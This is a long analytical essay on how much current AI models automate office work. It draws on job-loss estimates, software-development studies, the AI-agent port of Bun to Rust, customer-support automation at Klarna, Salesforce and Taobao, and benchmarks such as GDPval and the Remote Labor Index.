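Estimates of lost jobs are closer to the question of office automation, but they often don't start from what the models can do. *AI adoption could put 24 million knowledge-worker jobs at risk* (Rai) describes a November 2026 calculation by JP Morgan Wealth Management, in which the 24 million jobs would be lost over five years, at a rate of about 1.3% of the world's knowledge workers a year. The bank assumed that half of companies' spending on AI would go towards replacing workers, and that the AI would cost half as much as the people it replaced, so every dollar firms spend on AI removes a dollar of wages. Because the bank converted projected spending into lost jobs, its estimate would be the same whether the models could do the work or firms only believed they could.

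The loss would still be serious. If two-thirds of the jobs were American, about 2% of the country's payroll jobs would be lost each year, more than four times the rate at which manufacturing lost jobs in the 2000s. But more than nine in ten knowledge workers worldwide would still be employed after five years, so this would not amount to automating most office work. In October, Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could displace one worker in 11 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Its economist Joseph Briggs expects firms to delay most of the layoffs until a recession, as they have with earlier automation.

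*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models an extreme case in which, by 2030, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, economic growth reaches 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. That would meet most definitions of transformative AI, but the scenario assumes that models become much more capable by then. In the paper's modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030, slightly below the lowest of Anthropic's adjusted estimates for models that don't improve.

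For a report in November 2026, Anthropic's economists interviewed staff at 58 American companies that already use AI heavily, all of them Anthropic customers. According to Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026), a Hungarian news article, only two of the companies had eliminated a role entirely and laid someone off because of automation. Two-thirds were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI, and nine had cut back on outside contractors. One financial company had parted with well over a hundred foreign data processors and developers. Tasks that a firm has already described precisely enough to send abroad are easier to hand to an AI.

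The companies that gained most had also reorganised, for example by having developers help design the product and talk to customers. Six start-ups built around AI estimated that without it they would need, on average, four times as many staff. In hours, that is equivalent to AI doing three-quarters of the work instantly or about 94% of it five times faster. If ordinary firms could do the same, today's models would automate most office work. But the sample is very small, and the start-ups were enthusiastic customers guessing how many staff they would need without AI. Start-ups can also choose a business that suits the models' strengths, while an established firm has to deal with its existing customers, records and obligations.

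## Software development, where adoption has gone furthest

Software developers have taken up AI faster than most other workers. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, cite a survey in which more than 70% of developers said they used AI every day, while use in the wider workforce is still light. Software companies are therefore the closest thing to a trial of full adoption outside the AI companies. Their results probably overstate how well AI would do in most other office work, because code is easier to check.

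### The early trials

The first randomised trials found large gains on fairly small jobs. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026), a review of the research, cites a trial in which AI sped up a self-contained task by 55.8%, and trials with 4,867 developers at three firms in which AI increased the number of tasks completed by about 26%. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers a more complex task and estimated that AI cut their time on it by about 21%, with a wide margin of error.

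People still quote METR's trial of early 2025 as evidence that AI doesn't help good programmers. The trial covered 16 experienced open-source developers working on mature code. They forecast that AI would make them 24% faster, but it made them 19% slower, according to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026). Afterwards they still believed that it had sped them up. Developers who know a program well can take longer to check a model's suggestions than to write the code themselves.

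METR began a new trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time tasks took by 18% for developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and by 4% for new recruits. The uncertainty range of each estimate includes a 9% slowdown. Both probably understate the speedup, because developers withheld tasks that they expected AI to speed up. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, adds that some developers were no longer willing to work without AI, and warns against quoting the 18% as a measured gain. Many developers also now run several agents at once, which makes time spent per task a poor measure of productivity.

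Asking developers how much AI helps them is easier than running a trial, but less reliable. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents typically said that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers' estimates had been in the first trial.

### A company that set out to double its output

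Short trials can't show what developers learn over months of use. A study by He and colleagues used more than two years of records from a medium-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the main version. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues regard its results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

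The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

Some of that rise might have happened anyway. To allow for this, He and colleagues measured how much each developer's output had changed, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same over those months. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use the company had reached by April 2026. Two other methods, which compared adopters only with coworkers who had not yet adopted AI, put the average gain since adoption at about 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant by the usual test. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with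 use. It is therefore much more certain that AI raised output than how much it did so.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces to raise the counts their managers see. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests. The value of the extra changes is less clear. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests in general, and He and colleagues can't tell how many repaired faults that AI had recently introduced.

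Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI, and doubled only after about nine months. If output kept rising because people were learning to use the tools, most of the gain would still come without new models. But the company's developers also gained access to three better models from Anthropic during the study. The study tried to separate the effect of learning from that of better models by including the release dates in its calculations. When it added an invented release in August 2025, that release appeared to raise output as much as the real ones did, so the company's data can't show how much of the gain came from learning.

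Output rose by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. The newer projects also use more modern technology, which may explain part of the difference. This matters for the rest of the economy, since banks, insurers and governments run on old software.

### From code to users

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed software from the first line of code to the app store. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and used Microsoft's records to see when each began using AI tools. They compared each adopter with a similar developer in the same week of the previous year, because many people who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately.

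The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, a second kind of tool edits code alongside the developer, and a third works alone on an assigned task. A commit is a saved bundle of related changes. Commits rose by 40% with autocomplete, by 140% once developers had added the second kind of tool, and by 180% with all three. The increase was much smaller further along the process:

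| What developers produced | Increase after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Counting lines of code overstates the gain, because a model can write a hundred lines where ten would do. The later drop is harder to dismiss, and Demirer and colleagues attribute it to bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows, half the lower value Anthropic tried. In a simple case where the two start with equal weight, even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next step by only about 26%.

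Review is the bottleneck that researchers have measured best. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and reviewers commented on 21%, down from 39%. Automated reviewers covered 84%, up from about 19%. The company merged 85% of pull requests, down from 91%. The share it later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but a fault that nobody notices for a year would not appear in these figures.

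*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds a similar trend in 224 organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. Human review was less common where developers had automated more. Among heavily automated contributors, whom the study calls fleet operators, it fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Farrag describes data on more than 10,000 developers who merged 98% more pull requests but spent 91% more time on review, while their organisations delivered software no faster than before.

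Somebody also has to decide what to build. Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that writing and testing code takes up only 25% to 35% of the development process. Suppose an accounts department wants a program that holds back suspicious invoices. An agent might write it in an hour, but first someone has to ask the clerks what makes an invoice suspicious, and find out whether the finance director would rather pay a few bad ones than annoy a good supplier. Farrag, who reviewed 67 sources, concludes that vague specifications limit the reliability of AI-written software more than weak models do, though much of his evidence comes from older tools.

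Releases are a rough measure of what reaches users, because a team that publishes a new version every month publishes twelve a year, however many features it adds to each. The 30% could therefore understate the gain. Even 30% is similar to the gain manufacturers reported from electric drive, and the gain from AI took much less time.

The gain seems to disappear when software reaches the public. Demirer and colleagues studied new applications in Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new applications has risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's and Chrome's stores, but their total use in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, has not increased in any of the four. A growing share of new applications attract almost no users. The applications may be poor, or people may need time to discover them, and Demirer and colleagues can't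 tell which. People also have limited time to spend on their phones.

These figures leave out software that companies write for their own use. A tool that saves thirty clerks an hour a day each would be worth having, but it would never appear in an app store. AI could be doing a lot of good through such tools that the data don't capture.

### The port of Bun

One project got past most of these bottlenecks. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program for running and testing JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. He wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release the computer's memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and leaks. Another language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run. In May 2026, AI agents translated Bun's 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days. Sumner (2026) estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that this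 would have taken three engineers about a year. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model for much of the work.

Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files. After that, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. At least two other copies checked each change for mistakes, seeing only the change and not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it. Early on, the copies interfered with one another's files, so Sumner changed their instructions. In later rounds, the copies fixed whatever failed to compile or failed a test. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices.

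Several things made the result unusually easy to check. The new program had to do what the old one did, so nobody had to decide how it should behave. Bun's tests were written in a third language, so the same tests could run on both versions, and on some systems they made more than a million checks. Rust's compiler caught another class of errors. Sumner also had the authority to accept more than a million new lines that no person had reviewed one by one. A reader of the economist Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, describes the more usual situation, in which a developer who used AI to make shared code three times faster would probably never get colleagues to accept the change.

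The new version worked. Anthropic's Claude Code began running on it in June, and Sumner reports that "barely anyone noticed". In July, the programmer Simon Willison published a check that found traces of it in his own copy of Claude Code. Prisma, a company outside Anthropic, found that the new version no longer had a memory leak present in the previous one. Bun released it to everyone in August as part of version 1.4, which Demirer and colleagues would count as a single release, although Bun says it fixed more than 2,900 issues.

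Sumner lists 19 faults that the translation introduced, all since fixed. In one, Claude had left a temporary value in the code, which cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects reached the new limit. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why the old version had so many bugs if the tests were good enough to catch everything. Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with Sumner, but the question is fair. Tests can show that a translation matches the original in the cases somebody thought to check, but not that the original was right.

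The port is therefore strong evidence about translating existing software and weaker evidence about writing new software, where there is no finished example to work from. It also didn't replace three engineers, since Sumner says he would never have attempted it without AI.

### Share prices and programmers' pay

If AI makes programmers more productive, companies that employ many of them should become more valuable. Alex Blumenfeld of the University of California, Berkeley, Jonathon Hazell of the London School of Economics and two other economists used this idea to estimate the productivity gain. According to a column in Mint, they measured how strongly each company's shares moved with an index of AI stocks, then checked whether the link was stronger at companies that spent more on programmers' pay. They left out software companies and the chip industry because they sell AI or profit from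 it in other ways. They concluded that AI raised the value investors placed on software engineering between November 2022 and December 2025 by the same amount as a permanent 32.6% increase in its productivity would.

As a simplified example, suppose two retailers are alike except that one employs no programmers, while the other's future spending on programmers equals 10% of its market value. If good news about AI raises the second retailer's share price by 3.3 percentage points more than the first's, investors are acting as if its programmers had permanently become about a third more productive.

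This method captures benefits that official statistics might miss for years, but it measures what investors expect. They presumably expect better models, so the 32.6% includes gains that a freeze would prevent. They may also be too optimistic. A retailer with many programmers may also expect AI to improve its product recommendations or warehouses, and the method would credit those gains to programming unless the economists had fully allowed for them. Competition could bias the estimate downward because it can keep savings out of profit margins.

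Hanson is more sceptical. He points out that the total wages paid to programmers have not noticeably risen, though economists would predict a rise if AI had made programmers substantially more productive. He reasons that customers buy more of something when it becomes cheaper to produce.

Whether programmers' total pay rises depends on how much more software customers buy. Suppose AI doubles each programmer's output, wages stay the same and the price of software halves. If customers want three times as much software, companies need 50% more programmers, and total pay rises by 50%. If customers want exactly twice as much, total pay doesn't change, and if they want only 1.3 times as much, it falls by 35%. Flat pay could therefore mean that AI has raised productivity little, or that it has raised it a lot and demand has grown just enough to match. The flat use of new applications makes weak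 demand plausible. Hanson's observation still counts against a boom in which programmers are far more productive and customers want everything they can make.

Timing also weakens the objection. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) valued AI's contribution to American programming at $9.6 billion to $14.4 billion a year, or only about 2.4% of the wages companies spent on coding, going by its other figures. An effect that small would not be noticeable in total pay. Capable agents are more recent, and another reader of Hanson's blog replies that companies have not yet been through a single annual pay review or hiring plan since their executives began to adapt. This defence is reasonable in late 2026 but will be much weaker after another year or two of hiring.

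### What a better model would fix

A better model would help most with review. Reviewers could skip more of the code if it contained fewer mistakes, just as Infante's translation firm can drop its reviewer once errors are rare enough. Demirer and colleagues also expect the bottleneck to ease if models can take over later steps. Better models would probably help with old programs too, where an agent must understand many undocumented decisions before it can safely change anything.

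Companies can do some of this without a new model. They can write more tests with AI's help and decide in advance which changes need a person's approval. He and colleagues recommend planning review capacity as carefully as coding capacity. The Bun port shows how much an existing model can do with good tests. But bringing a twenty-year-old banking system up to Bun's standard of testing would cost a lot, and tests that record how a system behaves today are of little use for judging a new feature.

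Much of the shortfall arises after the code is written. In the GitHub data, pull requests rose 2.5 times and releases 1.3 times. Between those two steps, people decide what belongs in a product, get approval and set a date. A model that wrote perfect code would not speed up this work unless the company also let it make some of the decisions. Demirer told MIT Sloan that AI tools can deal with such delays unless the process depends on technical or institutional knowledge. Where it does, a company with today's models has to bring its developers closer to the people who have that knowledge, as some of the firms in Anthropic's interviews did. A model that learned on the job might acquire the knowledge itself, but a freeze would rule that out.

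Neither better models nor reorganisation would give people more hours to use consumer apps. The best prospects for extra demand for software are probably inside companies, in small tasks that never justified the cost of a programmer, if someone there has time to describe what the software should do and check the result.

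## Customer support, where companies have tried full automation

Some companies let AI answer customers directly, with nobody checking each reply, whereas in software people usually still approve what AI writes. Support is a good place to try this because the work is mostly text and speech, and companies already record how long each conversation took, whether it solved the problem and how the customer rated it. The volumes are also large. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping platform, received about 400,000 requests a day for chats about order problems in early 2024.

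Employers have good reason to try full automation. Industry estimates suggest that 60% of support workers leave each year and that each departure costs $10,000 to $20,000. Technology companies have also spent heavily on automating support. In June 2026, Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relations, agreed to pay about $3.6 billion for Fin, a company whose AI agent answers customers by chat, email and phone (Salesforce, 2026). A Salesforce survey found that 66% of customer service organisations used AI agents in 2026, up from 39% a year earlier. Salesforce sells such agents, so its figure may be high, but it is far above the roughly one-fifth of American firms that use AI at all. If AI can't take over support after all this effort, it is unlikely to take over office work that is harder to record and check.

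### An assistant for 5,172 support workers

The best-known study of AI in customer support, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), tested an assistant designed to help workers rather than replace them. It followed 5,172 support workers, most of them in the Philippines, at a large American company that sells software to small businesses. Their chats with customers averaged about 40 minutes, much of it spent finding out what was wrong. The assistant, built on an early version of OpenAI's GPT models, suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and the worker decided what to send.

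The company introduced the assistant mainly between October 2020 and January 2021, two years before ChatGPT. Because the company had few trainers and limited licences, people on the same team got access at different times. The researchers could therefore compare changes in each worker's results with changes among colleagues who did not yet have the assistant. Managers chose who went first, which could have distorted the comparison, but the effects were similar in a small earlier pilot that assigned access at random.

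Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour, about 2.3 instead of 2.0. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more than before and did slightly worse on quality. Workers with two months' experience who had the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months' experience who didn't.

These differences probably come from how the AI company trained the assistant. It used past conversations labelled by outcome and marked those handled by top performers, so the assistant could pass on habits the best workers already had, such as asking more questions before settling on a diagnosis. Workers kept some of the gain when the software failed, which suggests that they had learned from it. A model trained on thousands of recorded conversations did pass on some of what experienced support workers know, unlike the written notes in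 Patel's saxophone example, which failed to teach the skill.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not tell whether the company later hired fewer people. Workers solved 82% of problems before the assistant arrived, and that share hardly changed afterward. The productivity gain came from workers finishing chats faster and handling more of them at once.

A randomised experiment at Taobao found a much smaller gain in speed. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave about half of 5,940 fairly new support workers an assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Access to the assistant cut the time to identify the problem by 8.2%, but the length of the whole chat by only 1.1%, or about six seconds. This was partly because workers used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. Identifying the problem also took an average of only 36 seconds in a chat of nearly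 eight minutes, so even an instant diagnosis would have shortened the chat by less than 8%. Much of the remaining time was spent waiting for the seller or another system to approve the solution.

### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, was early in trying to replace support staff with AI rather than assist them. In February 2024 it announced that a chatbot built with OpenAI was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time staff, and it expected a gain of $40 million, according to Fortune (2024). It later said that the average time to resolve a problem had fallen from 11 minutes to two, and that it had cut hundreds of jobs and expected to cut more (Irish Examiner, *Swedish 'buy now pay later' firm Klarna says AI chatbots led to*).

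These are Klarna's own figures, and it published them while preparing to sell shares to the public. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told CBS News that the company was being open because it worried about the effects on society.

Klarna's chatbot took over two-thirds of its customer chats but may have replaced less than a quarter of its support labour. Sumability's *Klarna's AI Assistant Handles 2.3M Customer Chats, Cutting Work of 700 Employees*, an automated news summary and so a weak source, says that Klarna expected its support staff to fall from 3,000 to 2,300. If so, the chats the bot handled must have been much quicker than the rest, although some of the remaining staff presumably answered phone calls and emails, which the chat figure leaves out.

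Klarna then partly changed course. In mid-2025 Siemiatkowski said that people would provide "VIP" service while AI answered the easy questions. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* describes a plan to recruit support workers from among Klarna's own customers, who would log in when demand was high, much as Uber drivers do. Kate Leggett of the research company Forrester told Customer Experience Dive that Klarna had "overpivoted" to AI. But Klarna kept using it, and in November 2025 Siemiatkowski said that the AI was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved $60 million. Klarna still put the figure at more than 850 staff in early 2026, and its *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) credits "AI-enabled productivity gains" with helping to hold down costs.

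Models improved greatly between February 2024 and early 2026, yet Klarna's estimate of the work its AI did rose by only about a fifth, and growth in the number of customers probably explains part of that rise. Klarna's totals fit two explanations for why the rise was so small. Permissions, poor records and customers' wishes may keep the remaining cases with people, in which case a better model would make little difference. Or those cases may be too hard for the newer models as well.

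### Salesforce

Salesforce put its own AI agent, Agentforce, on its help site around the start of 2025. That September its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said the agent had held about 1.5 million conversations with customers and people had held about as many, according to ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support*. He also said the company had cut its support staff from about 9,000 to about 5,000.

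In People Matters' *Salesforce says fewer support roles needed as AI cuts workload, redeploys employees*, a spokesperson gave a milder account, saying Salesforce was not actively cutting jobs. The company, they said, had stopped refilling support posts as cases fell and had moved hundreds of people into sales and other work. Both accounts could be true, because at the industry's typical turnover, a department that stopped hiring would shrink by nearly half within a year without layoffs.

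Salesforce's claims about how many cases AI resolves have varied:

| When | Claim about Salesforce's own AI support | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Resolves 84% of support cases without a person | Cyntexa |
| April 2026 | 2.6 million conversations, 63% resolved, customers as satisfied as with people | Engage Evolution |
| Mid-2026 | 4.3 million inquiries, 70% resolved | Agile Brand Guide |

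Cyntexa is a technology consultancy, and like the other two sites, it repeats Salesforce's own claims. The first 2.6 million took more than a year, so the total could hardly have reached 4.3 million a few months later if Salesforce had counted the same thing both times. The percentages probably measure different things too, so they can't show whether the AI was getting better.

By late 2026, Salesforce was expanding its AI support business and had introduced a ready-made help agent priced by the number of cases it resolves. Salesforce says that Fin's own model, which Fin trained for customer support, resolves more cases than the best general models on sale. If so, Bricken and Douglas were right that training on one kind of office work can make up for some of a model's weaknesses. Companies could keep using models already trained this way even in a strict freeze.

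### How much of the work AI has taken over

The companies that have tried hardest to automate support say AI now handles between half and two-thirds of their customer conversations, and that they need between a quarter and just under half fewer support staff. If service quality and the amount of work stayed the same, Klarna's planned reduction would mean about 30% more output per worker, and Salesforce's would mean 80% more. Both gains are much larger than the 15% from the early assistant, but neither company is close to replacing all its support staff.

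Even these figures may be too high. Benioff's 1.5 million conversations between customers and staff took place over about nine months, a rate of two million a year. Salesforce's *The #1 agentic help solution*, a page about why the company introduced the AI agent, says that the support team received around two million requests a year. If both figures count the same thing, staff were answering as many requests as before, and the AI's conversations were additional. They may have been with customers who would otherwise have searched the help site, which gets more than 60 million visits a year, or given up. That would help customers but would not replace any labour. This explanation is hard to reconcile, however, with Salesforce's statement that the number of cases had fallen.

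Using AI for a large share of support cases doesn't always save much labour. Salesforce's *Reddit drives revenue with Agentforce-powered advertiser support* (2025) claims that AI kept 46% of cases in Reddit's advertising business from reaching a person. It puts the time saved at 760 hours a year, which is less than half of one full-time job.

### Why some cases still reach a person

Each company reports all the cases that AI passes on as a single total, so outsiders can't work out how much each cause contributes. But the two studies of assistants and the companies' statements show how each cause works.

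Some cases need a decision that the AI has no authority to make. Taobao's customers first talk to a chatbot that can offer solutions only from a fixed list. Those it can't help go to a person, who may have to wait for a seller to agree, and a better model would not make the seller answer faster. The company could give the AI more authority, but the AI might then give some refunds it shouldn't. Suppose a case costs $5 when a person handles it and the average refund is $20. If fraudsters didn't learn to exploit the AI, letting it decide alone would save the company money as long as it gave wrong refunds in fewer than one case in four.

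Missing records cause similar trouble. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give the example of a customer who can't track employees' hours during business trips. If she has the premium version of the software, the support worker has to find the fault. If she has the standard version, she needs to upgrade. Even a very capable model can't determine which answer is right without a record of which version she bought. Engineers can connect the model to the customer records, though this takes more work when the records are spread across several old systems. A company could keep reducing both groups of cases without a better model.

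Other customers want a person. Salesforce says it keeps staff for conversations that need expertise and empathy, and its customers can still open a case with the support team. Klarna offers human attention to favoured customers as a "VIP" service. Some people probably ask for a human only because chatbots have failed them before, and a more reliable AI might win them over. Neither company has published figures on how many would change their minds.

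Errors are harder to count because a customer who believes a wrong answer or gives up may never come back, and the company may record the case as resolved. Customer ratings don't solve this problem. At Taobao, the assistant slightly raised ratings, but customers returned with the same problem within three days just as often as before. They seem to have enjoyed the chats more without getting better solutions. Equal satisfaction with Salesforce's AI and its staff is therefore weak evidence that both solve the same share of problems. Human support is a modest standard, though, since about 38% of Taobao's customers came back within three days of talking to a human.

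The last group is problems the model can't solve, many of them because nobody has solved them before. The early assistant offered no suggestion when its training data contained too few similar cases. At the software company, managers met each worker every week and might explain how to deal with a new bug. Once someone has found a solution, the company can write it down for the AI, but it still needs people who can find new ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues noticed that the best workers increasingly followed the assistant's suggestions, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. If those workers stop writing their own replies, or the company stops employing them, later versions of the AI will have fewer good examples of how to handle new problems.

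## Whole freelance projects and whole shops given to AI

When a support chatbot passes a case to a person, outsiders usually can't tell whether the model failed or the company had not let it act. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing the model outside a company. They give it a complete piece of work and all the files it needs, then judge the result against a professional's. Two benchmarks do this for work on a computer. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, reports that in February 2026 the best model matched or beat professionals on 74% of the tasks in one and on 4% of the projects in the other.

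### Office tasks and freelance projects

OpenAI built the benchmark with the higher scores, GDPval. It covers 44 occupations, mostly done on computers, from the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager has to prepare a quotation for medical equipment from a spreadsheet of prices. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) estimate in *GDPval* that the average task takes a professional seven hours.

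To grade a task, another expert in the same occupation compares the model's work with the professional's without being told which is which. OpenAI graded 220 tasks this way, and each comparison took more than an hour. The graders could sometimes guess which work was the model's, because some models have a recognisable style. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the 2025 tests, when experts rated 47.6% of its work as good as or better than the professional's. The 74% score in February 2026 was for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro.

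The Remote Labor Index consists mostly of projects that clients had already paid for. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of AI, and Scale AI, which supplies training data, bought samples of past work from freelancers on the freelancing website Upwork. They kept 240 projects (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). The average project took the freelancer 28.9 hours and cost $633, although half cost $200 or less. One freelancer spent 60 hours on a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features.

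The agent gets the client's brief and the input files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best of six agents, Manus, completed 2.5% of projects to that standard. Those projects were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so its few successes were mostly cheap jobs. Across all six agents, evaluators judged 45.6% of deliverables to be of poor quality and 35.7% to be incomplete, including a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

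The scores then rose quickly:

| Date | Best model | Projects finished acceptably |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. According to The Decoder, the first published score was slightly different because evaluators had graded only 218 projects when the American government restricted access to Fable 5. The November ranking comes from a Dutch news article, Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026). Fable 5.2 finished almost twice as many projects as the next model, Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 21.3%. GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%.

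The Center for AI Safety says the best score has been doubling every three months and that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. Welingelichte Kringen points out that this is a forecast, and that a percentage can't keep doubling for long. The benchmark covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require talking to the client, working in a team or waiting months for the result, so 41% of these projects may be a much smaller share of all remote work.

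### Why the scores were so far apart

Brand and Burnham note that GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both supply all the necessary information, so the freelance projects don't leave more for the model to find out. Models also don't consistently do worse on longer tasks. On GDPval, they did best on tasks of under two hours and worse as tasks got longer, but on the Remote Labor Index, their success rate stayed level or rose slightly with the hours a project had taken a person. A 3D animation takes a person days because it involves many fiddly details. A skilled musician can transcribe a tune fairly quickly, but models still can't do this reliably.

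The kind of file matters more. GDPval tasks mostly call for documents, spreadsheets and slides, which are close to the text that language models are trained on. The freelance projects more often call for video, audio, engineering drawings and 3D models. To check such work, an agent has to open it in specialist software and look or listen. Agents are weak at this, so they often miss their own mistakes. In one project, a client wanted a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied a good-looking one, but made it with an image generator, and the actual 3D model was crude and misshapen.

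A freelance project also has many parts that must agree, and one bad part can spoil it. Suppose a project has ten parts, the client accepts it only if all ten are good, and the agent's mistakes on them are independent. An agent that gets each part right 69% of the time finishes about 2.5% of projects. At 83% it finishes about 16%, and at 91.5% about 41%. To finish 90% of projects, it would have to get each part right about 99% of the time. The benchmark's projects aren't this uniform, but the example shows how steady improvement on the parts can look like a sudden jump in the share of projects finished.

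Both benchmarks probably overstate how well models would do in an office, where nobody gathers the files for them first. OpenAI tested this by cutting GDPval's instructions to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out what it needed to know.

A third benchmark, APEX-Agents, includes some of the mess of real work by putting the relevant files among duplicates and unrelated projects. Its tasks come from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and each takes an expert about two hours. The best score in February 2026 was 30%. But the tasks were deliberately chosen to be hard for models, so the mess explains only part of the low score.

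### Full marks and partial credit

A score can change enormously depending on whether a test counts only finished work or gives partial credit. OSWorld 2.0 is a set of 108 professional tasks on a desktop computer, and the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. The agent has to carry information between programs, old records and a situation that changes as it works, according to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which introduced the test.

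*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which describes software for running agents on such work, explains the two ways of scoring it. One counts only tasks that earn full marks, while the other averages the marks across all tasks, including partly finished ones. An early score of 20.6% used the first method and a later score of 72.6% used the second, so the difference between them can't be read as progress.

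Suppose an agent has to update five supplier records in each task and always gets one wrong. It scores 80% with partial credit and zero without it. An accounts department could use its work if somebody knew which record was wrong, but otherwise a clerk would have to check all five. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists causes of failure on OSWorld 2.0, including losing track of constraints, missing facts that don't appear on the screen, and failing to verify results. A person reading the agent's final report might not notice any of these.

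### The cost of checking

An attempt that counts as a failure may still be useful. OpenAI had other experts re-examine GDPval tasks where GPT-5's work had lost to a professional's. They thought GPT-5's version was better in 23% of cases and judged about 29% bad or worse, including roughly 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use. They found the remaining half or so usable but weaker than the professional's work.

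Even good work takes time to check. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how much time an expert would save by asking a model first, reviewing its work and redoing the task if it wasn't good enough:

speed-up = H / (M + R + (1 − w) × H)

On average, the experts needed 404 minutes to do a task alone and 109 minutes to review the model's result. GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times as fast as the experts, but only 39% of it was good enough. After including the time experts would need to review every result and redo the inadequate ones, using GPT-5 was only 1.12 times as fast as having the experts work alone. With the older GPT-4o, experts would have lost time.

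With GPT-5's speed and a success rate of 74%, the formula gives a speed-up of about 1.85. If the model never failed but the expert still reviewed everything, the speed-up would be about 3.6. The formula probably understates the speed-up, because experts get quicker at reviewing with practice and can often repair a weak draft instead of starting again. But it leaves out the harm from a catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses.

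Freelance projects seem easier to check. Evaluators took an average of 11.4 minutes, though they could compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, which a real client couldn't do. If clients could judge nearly as quickly, they could try Fable 5.2 first and hire freelancers only for the 59% of projects it failed. If its successes were spread evenly across long and short projects, the same projects would take 41% fewer freelancer hours, and output per hour would rise by about 70%.

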